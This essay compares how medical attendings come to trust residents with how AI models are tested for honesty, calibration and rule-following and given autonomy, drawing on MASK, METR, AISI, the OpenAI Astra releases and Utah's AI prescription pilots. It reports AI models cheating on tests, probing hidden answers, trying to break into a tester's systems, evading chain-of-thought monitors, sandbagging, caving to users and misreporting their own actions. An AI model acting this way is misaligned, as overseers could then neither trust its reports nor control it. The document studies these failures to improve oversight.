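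Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a later experiment that used the same method and also found that larger and more capable models weren't reliably more honest.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, the top score is 96.3%, compared with 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the score is the share of cases without a lie, so it includes cases where the model gives an evasive answer or lacks a belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25 to 35% of the total. A model that scores 95% and evades or lacks a belief in 30% of cases is openly honest in only 65%. The blog post *Smarter Models Lie Less* makes this criticism and adds that it would be bad if newer models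 were just getting better at evading.

If an attending asks whether the resident examined the patient's back and she replies that back pain has many causes, she hasn't lied, but he still has to examine the back himself.

A model can appear honest because it is malfunctioning. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tried to train deception out of two models and checked the result on MASK cases. One version of the training gave the model QwQ a low lie rate, but in 32% of its attempts under pressure it never finished reasoning, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had not been asked.

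The leaderboard also combines different kinds of deception into a single score. In 27% of its cases, the instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Misleading the user in this way is a serious fault, but the model is obeying one of the people it works for, unlike a resident who deceives her own attending. The cases closest to a made-up examination finding are probably those in which the model invents statistics (8.4%) or sticks to a falsehood it has already told (11%).

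Pressure can also come from a user who is mistaken. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this with a method called HAUNT. Republic World's *New Study Finds Claude Pushes Back, Gemini and DeepSeek Cave In* (2026) describes its three stages. A model writes true and false statements about a film or book, then checks those statements without being told which it wrote, and then a user presents the false ones to it as true. Claude resisted best, while Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek often agreed with the user and sometimes added details about scenes that don't exist. Repeated nudging raised false agreement by nearly 29%.

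In WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026), Ashique KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers, says that a model may go along with something it had identified as a lie, perhaps to please the user. A resident might do the same when a senior surgeon says, "The abdomen was soft, wasn't it?" Giving way isn't always dishonest, though, because a user's claim is some evidence. MASK leaves out prompts that offer the model new evidence, so a changed answer can't simply reflect a changed belief.

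### Confidence, declining and asking

For an AI system, discernment of limits starts with calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To compare two models, an evaluator can ask each one 100 questions, record its confidence in each answer, and check that confidence against how often it was right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, model A | Right, model B |
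|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Models A and B each get 75 of 100 answers right, with an average stated confidence of 75%, but only A is calibrated. Of the answers A gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right, and of those it gives with 60% confidence, 60% are right. Someone who accepts the 90% answers and checks the rest will accept 5 wrong answers from A and 15 from B.

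Calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that said "75%" after every answer would also be calibrated here, but that wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Similarly, a resident who says she is fairly sure about every patient doesn't help her attending decide which ones to check.

Confidence matters most when the model can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and declining scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Model A should therefore answer only the questions it is 90% sure about, which earns 45 − 15 = 30 points. If it answered everything, it would earn nothing. Model B would lose 10 points by following the same policy, so it would do better by declining every question. On a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, both models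 should answer every question even when they are unsure, so the test rewards the kind of guessing that an attending fears in a resident.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 at avoiding hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report Anthropic published with the model, described "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but hallucinated slightly more.

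A model can become more accurate and also hallucinate more if it declines fewer questions. An older model might get 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and decline 30. A newer one might get 70 right and 12 wrong, and decline 18. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The newer model may be better for finding a restaurant, but it probably isn't for choosing a drug dose.

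*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which develops tests for Dutch government use, scores whether a model acknowledges its limits instead of confidently making something up. Its prompts vary in topic and language difficulty, which seems wise because a model that admits ignorance to a lawyer should also admit it to someone who writes simple Dutch. Any test of this kind needs to include questions the model can answer. Otherwise a model could get full marks by declining every question, just as a resident could by phoning the supervisor about every patient.

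Asking for clarification is closer to what attendings mean by a timely call. A tester could measure it with pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. For example, the user says which of two files to delete in one version but forgets to in the other. A good agent goes ahead in the first case and asks in the second. Counting only how often the agent asks wouldn't show whether it asks when it needs to, just as counting a resident's calls doesn't show whether she calls at the right times.

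### Shortcuts as a measure of conscientiousness

To judge whether a resident is conscientious, an attending would like to see what the resident does when skipping a step is easy and unlikely to be noticed. Testers of AI agents often see how agents behave in this situation, partly because agents take shortcuts in tests meant to measure something else.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's skill by its "time horizon". A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted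 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They can differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose that in ten long tasks a model succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops the four tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so counting cheating as failure places it below the length of these tasks, and counting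 it as success places it above. Dropping tasks also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long ones.

None of the three methods shows what the model would have done without the shortcut. It might have solved some of those tasks properly. Similarly, when a resident copies yesterday's examination into today's notes, the attending can't tell from the copying whether the resident is able to examine the patient.

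The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models for cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system while staying within stated limits. An automated monitor then searched the record of each attempt for actions outside those limits. All five cheated some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports each model's rate, based on 475 runs per model.

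| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Chance could shift each rate by two or three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out in METR's tests but doesn't here. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

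One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a setup error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. The model also failed to recognize a limit. It should have reported that the task couldn't be solved, just as a resident who can't do what the attending asked should phone and say so.

AISI doesn't assume that models that cheat intend to deceive. When it asked models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. They may have misread the rules, particularly in a task that told them to hack. But Anthropic reports some evidence against innocent misunderstanding for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions on a user's behalf, and analyses of its internal activity indicated that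 it registered these actions as transgressions at the time.

GPT-4o had a better record on MASK, where the question was whether a particular statement was true. Its rate of admission was low in this test, where it had to judge its own conduct against a set of rules, which leaves more room for excuses. An attending would likewise learn more by asking "Did you listen to the back of the chest?" than "Did you do a proper examination?"

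### Why fluent language is a weaker cue

Attendings rely heavily on how a trainee presents a case, and this works fairly well with trainees. In the Australian study of students' reports, supervisors had full confidence in 70% of the accurate reports but in only 17% of the others. Putting the relevant findings together usually takes some understanding, so a student who hasn't understood the patient tends to give a report that shows it.

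A language model learns to produce fluent, well-organized text on any subject, so its fluency is much less closely tied to whether it is right. Suppose it writes convincingly in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. If 79% of its answers are right, as with the students' reports, a convincing answer has only a little over a 79% chance of being right. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any cue that is about as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

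Training can make this worse. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* quotes Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research as saying, "We reward them on the basis of what looks good to us." If raters prefer confident answers and can't check them, training will favor confidence whether or not the answer is right. Medical trainees also learn to please the person listening, but they don't go through millions of scored practice rounds.

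Small signs of care, such as precise details, are also less reliable in a model's report than in a resident's. A resident who gives the exact time of a blood test probably looked at the chart, but a model can produce an exact time just as easily without checking. A reader does better to ask for something checkable, such as the line in the record that gives the time, and then check it.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

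Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of misconduct. This monitoring is a little like an attending's backstage checks of a resident's orders, except that the attending would also be reading the resident's private notes.

The method only works if the incriminating reasoning appears in the text. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without any reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each step, and it rarely wrote anything before the step that broke the rules. Other models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating, and in some runs took it anyway.

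In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this evidence was getting weaker. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the new model GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast, a trade news site, puts this control at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning.

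*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, describes how OpenAI tested this under two conditions. In one, the testers left the model's behavior alone. In the other, they pushed it to evade the monitors. Under that pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Because the testers told it to evade, these results show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. But the decrease also appeared in the standard tests, where nobody had told it to hide anything. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in innocent-looking text.

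OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. That is encouraging, but misbehavior is flagged only if it is detected. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor flags 80 cases with Sol and 40 with Astra. Astra would get half the flags without behaving any better. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to count misbehavior that leaves traces outside the chain of thought, such as a deleted file or a forbidden connection. OpenAI also found that Astra does better in separate tests of whether it stays within its authorized scope, which helps to the extent that those tests score actions.

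METR had anticipated the problem in June. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought, since a model penalized for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave it out. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. This concern is reasonable, but it puts developers in an odd position because both many flags and few flags can count against a model. Only evidence about how well the monitor works can show which interpretation is right. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

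Others worry more about where the technique leads. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing it out as text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy and extend the design until humans couldn't read a model's reasoning at all, though it didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

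### Models that recognize tests

A resident who knows that her attending reads every blood result may work differently from one who thinks she is alone. Models can also notice when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about the test environment. Anthropic reports significant rates of such awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and says it is "not always verbalized", so testers can't rely on searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" to detect it.

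Suppose a model recognizes 800 of 1,000 test cases as tests and takes no shortcuts in them, but takes shortcuts in 10% of the other 200. The tester counts 20 shortcuts and reports a rate of 2%. In real work, with no signs of a test, the rate would be 10%.

The error could also go the other way, with the tests overstating how often models would cheat in real work. AISI's models cheated in exercises that probably looked like exercises, and a model might take a game's rules less seriously than a company's. So both the size and the direction of the bias are uncertain.

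Test designers try to make their cases look like ordinary work. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts written by language models, which tend to feature names like John Doe and ABC Company. They also left out obvious fiction and requests to say silly things. Developers can also check what models do in real use. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That figure includes only what the monitoring caught.

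### Thousands of identical cases

In some ways a model is far easier to assess than a resident. A tester can give a model the same patient on the same night as often as the budget allows, and the model won't remember the earlier attempts, which is impossible to arrange with a resident.

The clearest advantage of testing AI models over supervising residents is that testers can find rare faults. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 cases, a tester who runs 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. An attending who checks 60 of a resident's results has about a 6% chance of catching a fault that rare. Attendings never learn how often a resident invents findings with anything close to the precision that AISI got from 475 runs per model.

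Testers can also repeat a question to an AI system and change only one thing each time, which is hard to do with trainees because a resident would soon notice. MASK does something similar by comparing a model's answers about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. A tester could go further and increase that pressure in small steps to find the point at which the answer changes.

Researchers can train an AI model to lie under known conditions, which no residency program could do with a trainee. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) draws on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four models. For one part of the collection, its creators trained the models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a time in the evening. Because the same model answers correctly without the trigger, researchers know which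 wrong answers are lies in the relevant sense.

With cases like these, researchers can test probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes are effective at detecting sabotage and can catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. If this holds up, probes would partly make up for chains of thought that leave out evidence of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), published a month earlier, reports failures when a model plays a character who denies the facts. The researchers first asked each question five times in the model's ordinary role and kept only those it answered correctly, so they could be fairly sure that its false answers in character were not mistakes. It is also unclear whether a probe that detects lies researchers have trained or requested will detect lies that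 arise on their own.

Still, running an unrealistic test 3,000 times measures precisely how a model behaves in that test, but not necessarily how it behaves in real use. A model that recognizes the test may do so in every run. An attending works with a resident for only a few nights, but those nights involve real patients, tiredness and the temptation not to call. Some of the testing also has to start again when a developer replaces a model with a new version, as Opus 5's slightly higher rate of hallucination illustrates.

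The table lists the cues an attending might use, how a tester can measure each in an AI system, and what is most likely to spoil the result.

| Cue | Measurement | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | Success on tasks with known answers | Shortcuts that look like successes |
| Truthfulness | Answers to the same question with and without pressure | Evasive or broken replies that count as not lying |
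| Discernment of limits | Stated confidence against the rate of being right, and declining or asking when information is missing | Scoring that rewards guessing, or rewards declining everything |
| Conscientiousness | Share of runs in which the model breaks the rules of a task | Cheating the monitor misses, and rules the model misunderstood |
| Fluent presentation | How much more often convincing answers are right than unconvincing ones | Training that makes right and wrong answers equally convincing |
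| Written reasoning | Share of known misconduct that a monitor finds by reading it | Reasoning that leaves out the misconduct |
| Good behavior when unobserved | Comparison of test results with monitored real use | Models that recognize tests, and monitors that miss things in both settings |

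## Records of autonomy granted to AI systems

Even after an AI system has been tested, somebody has to decide what real work it may do and who will check it. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), including Olle ten Cate, propose that medical educators make this decision much as they do for trainees. They have in mind tools for teaching and administration, such as programs that screen medical school applications or assess the quality of written feedback.

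Educators would first name the task, as they do with an EPA. They would then judge the tool's ability (whether it does the task accurately), integrity (whether it is transparent and honest) and benevolence (whether it follows ethical principles), and choose its role on an entrustment scale made for AI. The table illustrates how such a scale could work by applying the five-level scale for trainees to application screening.

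| Level for a trainee | What it could mean for a screening tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Observe | The tool scores last year's applications, and nobody uses the scores |
| 2. Work under direct supervision | Staff read every application and check the tool's score before deciding |
| 3. Work under indirect supervision | Staff read only the applications that the tool marks as uncertain |
| 4. Work without supervision | The tool rejects applicants, and staff look at a sample afterwards |
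| 5. Supervise others | The tool checks the scores of other tools |

At level 3, staff depend on the tool to recognize which applications it can't judge. This is humility in the A RICH sense, which Gin's 2024 chapter added to the qualities of a trustworthy trainee. The AI proposal instead uses the older trio of ability, integrity and benevolence. A tool that reports uncertainty could count as honest, but it would be safer to test separately whether it recognizes its limits, because a tool can honestly report everything it detects and still fail to detect that an application is unusual.

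A later article, *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, gives examples of what AI might and might not be trusted to do. A chatbot may be useful for low-stakes practice in taking a history but unsafe as the only source of feedback on how a student talks to patients. A tool that can suggest another way to explain a concept shouldn't decide whether a learner advances. The proposals are sensible, but neither article shows how people use AI systems when they have work to finish.

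### Programmers and their coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. The table compares users by how many sessions they have had. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user.

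| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. An attending makes a similar change when he stops standing beside a resident and listens from the next room.

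Auto-approval may have risen for reasons other than growing trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve everything stop paying attention to what they approve. Someone who turns the prompts off because they are tiresome doesn't necessarily trust the agent more. People who had bad experiences may also have quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group could have been more trusting from the start.

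The interruptions are some evidence that users keep watching, but not all of them are corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more help. Users can also only interrupt mistakes they notice. To find out whether oversight kept up with autonomy, researchers would have to review the uninterrupted turns and count those that users should have interrupted.

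Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) or get approval before an action (11%). Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

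Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This seems to be the reverse of what attendings do, since they supervise more closely when a case is difficult. But complexity isn't the same as risk. A compiler (a program that translates code) is very complicated to write, but if it doesn't work, the programmer can throw it away. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

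Claude classified these actions, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true percentages are probably lower. The study also covers only one company's models and mostly software work, and code is unusually easy to test before anyone depends on it. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily improving safety. That conclusion is reasonable for code, though the company has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic expects people to give up step-by-step approval more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

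### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine is one of those fields, and Utah requires this kind of approval. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and names the drug, and the system checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. The system may not start or change a treatment, or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

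The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) sets out three phases for AI prescription renewals. In the first, a clinician must authorize every renewal. In the second, the AI issues the prescription and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians review a random sample. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. Residents move from direct to indirect supervision in a similar way, but here the state has written down the steps in advance.

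Other accounts of the steps differ. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% after that. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. With ten categories, Fortune's version would mean doctors reviewed 2,500 renewals before the AI worked alone, ten times as many as in Stanford's.

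So far the difference hasn't mattered, because the pilot hasn't left its first phase. In October, nine months after the agreement, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The percentages that Doctronic's doctors reported for the first five months work out roughly as follows.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Per 100 requests |
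|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought it too cautious | 9 |

When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it and usually would have approved it. The company counts approval by either doctor as agreement, which raises the agreement rate on renewals the AI recommended from 91% to 97%. This method is generous, because a second opinion sought only when the first doctor didn't approve can raise the rate but not lower it.

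The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, makes a fairer comparison. Reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, like an attending hearing a resident present a patient the attending hasn't seen. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the file would look complete and both doctors could approve it. A doctor who approves nine renewals out of ten may also start to skim, which could inflate the agreement. The state could check for both problems by sending in actors posing as patients with a dangerous symptom that they mention only if asked.

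About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

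In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had told it about the agreement beforehand and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state declined to suspend the pilot, but it removed at least one drug from the list, began an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the board.

The slides describe the system's overcaution as "good", though one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. It is reasonable to want fewer than nine overcautious cases in every 100, since they are a nuisance to patients, but the same caution may also produce some of the 19 referrals that the doctors agreed with. Somebody would need to check whether the system still makes those referrals after the tuning.

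### How much a passed stage proves

Utah has since approved three more clinical pilots. One is an app from Nolla Health that uses photographs and a medical history to choose creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor is to review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 in weekly batches. After that, a doctor will check at least 10% once a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

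Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives definite conditions for each step, of a kind that clinical competency committees rarely have. The reviewing doctors must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't get the drug.

The first condition works fairly well even with 100 patients. A system whose true rate of agreement is 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95%. The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because few patients will have a hard stop. If two in every 100 do and the AI misses a third of them, it would still have about an even chance of getting through 100 patients without a miss. Actors would help with this too, since the state could send 50 of them to play patients with hard stops instead of waiting for two real ones.

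Acne creams are a sensible place to start giving an AI system autonomy, because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Supervisors also choose a new trainee's first unsupervised patient so that a mistake would probably do little harm. But a good record with acne creams is weak evidence of how an AI system would handle blood thinners.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

Utah started with close supervision and plans to loosen it. In 2026 OpenAI twice tightened supervision, once for a model its own staff were using and once for a model it was about to release.

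OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around, whereas earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user. In one case it published its results somewhere the user hadn't allowed. OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't caught this behavior, and the company paused internal access.

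Chad, the first-year resident in the meningitis case, did something similar when he went ahead with the lumbar puncture without permission. He was trying to help the patient, and he had the persistence that programs want in a doctor.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work, because each step may look acceptable when the result isn't. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. Similarly, an attending who approves a resident's orders one at a time could miss that together they amount to a plan he rejected that morning.

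OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way. This is a reasonable way to restore trust after an incident, but the replay is a lenient test because the safeguards were developed in response to these same incidents. A new kind of failure could still get through, as the first ones did.

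The second decision came on September 28, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reports its work to users. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. An attending would find that combination especially worrying, because he would normally learn from the resident's own report that she had overstepped.

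According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within bounds. Training a model not to give up may also make it less likely to observe limits, though OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems after a separate incident and had recently resumed it with internet access cut off. Cutting off access makes the training safer without making the models more trustworthy, and it removes a chance to see whether they would stay within bounds with the internet available.

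### Versions and grounded trust

Grounded trust comes from experience with someone over time, so it requires someone who stays roughly the same. A resident who returns on Monday is the same person who left on Friday, with slightly more experience. A fixed version of an AI model can be more constant than that, since it doesn't get tired or have a bad week, but only until the developer replaces it.

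A new version of an AI system isn't always an improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next version, GPT-6.1, fell short in this respect. An attending would be very surprised if a careful resident came back from a holiday faster and keener but less truthful about what she had done.

Users don't seem to rebuild their trust from scratch with each new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because users were coming to trust the tool more. If so, part of what looks like grounded trust in a model is presumptive trust in its maker, much as an attending might trust a new resident because the last one from the same medical school was good.

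After an update, a user has to decide how far the old version's record applies to the new one. If the old version did 300 tasks without a serious failure, he can be fairly confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such tasks. Thirty good tasks with the new version would, on their own, only rule out a failure rate above about 10%. The old record is still some evidence if the developer changed little, but the user usually can't tell how much has changed. He could keep a set of past tasks, including a few where the right thing was to stop and ask, and rerun them after each update.

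### Copies and second opinions

Residents make different mistakes from one another, so if one misses a drug interaction, the colleague who takes over in the morning may well catch it. But copies of the same model are likely to share faults because they come from the same training.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe renewals and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same renewal in 1% of unsafe cases. If they are copies that always miss the same ones, that figure is 10%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. If about half of each reviewer's misses are shared, it is about 5%. A company that has one copy check another therefore needs to measure how often they fail together. A different model might be a better checker, but models trained on similar text may share faults too.

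A fault in an AI system can also affect more patients than a resident's mistake. A resident with a mistaken idea about a drug can only harm her own patients, while Doctronic's founders thought their system could serve tens of thousands of people in its first year. If doctors checked a random 10% of renewals, an average of nine patients would get their drug through renewals with the same fault before a doctor checked one. With monthly checks, the number would probably be higher.

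Because copies of an AI system share faults, discovering a fault in one can lead to a repair in all of them. When OpenAI retrained its long-running model to retain its instructions, every later copy benefited, whereas an attending's correction of one resident teaches the others nothing unless somebody tells them. Shared faults are therefore a stronger argument for careful monitoring than for refusing to use such systems.

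### Who answers for a mistake

A resident who harms a patient may be distressed by it, or may lose her reputation or license. An AI system has no license, and nobody has shown that harming a patient would distress it. Its maker and the doctors who use it do have something at stake, so a patient needs to know which of them will be held responsible for a mistake.

In Utah, liability for an AI system's errors has been less clear than it should be. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. The company has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the system, according to IT Brief UK, and one of its founders said "we will take the risk". The state has since had Doctronic revise its terms to clarify liability. The three newer agreements suspend some state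 rules but do not protect anyone from lawsuits. Each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name although no clinician writes it, and late in the pilot that clinician may be answerable for a prescription no doctor has read.

A personal stake makes people careful, but it also gave Chad a reason to put off calling the attending. GPT-6.1 Astra has no career to protect, yet its accounts of its own work were inaccurate. This suggests that training can produce something like concealment without any fear of being found out.

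Companies also have mixed incentives. Doctronic would lose a great deal if a patient died, but it gains if the state lets its system work alone. Its own doctors also supplied the early figures, so there is good reason for the independent evaluation. Hospitals have a similar problem when they depend on residents' work and also decide whether the residents are ready to do it.

### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

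Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. If an alarm clock you rely on fails, you are annoyed. If a friend who promised to wake you doesn't bother, you feel let down, because she owed you something. On this view, AI systems are like the clock. They have no goodwill and can't make a promise in the full sense, so it makes no sense to hold a failure against them. People who talk about trusting an AI may also blame it and overlook the company that built it.

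Gin's 2024 chapter gives this side some support, since it treats benevolence as what separates trust from a bet. The 2025 proposal keeps benevolence for AI but defines it as alignment with ethical principles. A tool could meet that definition without caring about anyone, as a well-written hospital protocol does, so a skeptic would say the proposal no longer describes benevolence.

One argument for speaking of trust in an AI agent is that, unlike a clock, it can follow a restriction or find a way around it, and it can give a false account of what it did. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires only vulnerability to another party, and something that takes instructions and reports back is at least arguably a party. People also speak of trusting hospitals and banks, which have no feelings either.

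The reliance side seems right about blame, because if a renewal harms a patient, somebody has to explain and compensate, and software can't. But a user who treats an agent like a clock will measure only how often it gets the answer right. That would miss problems with permission and candor, which are what held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the trust side seems right about what to check.

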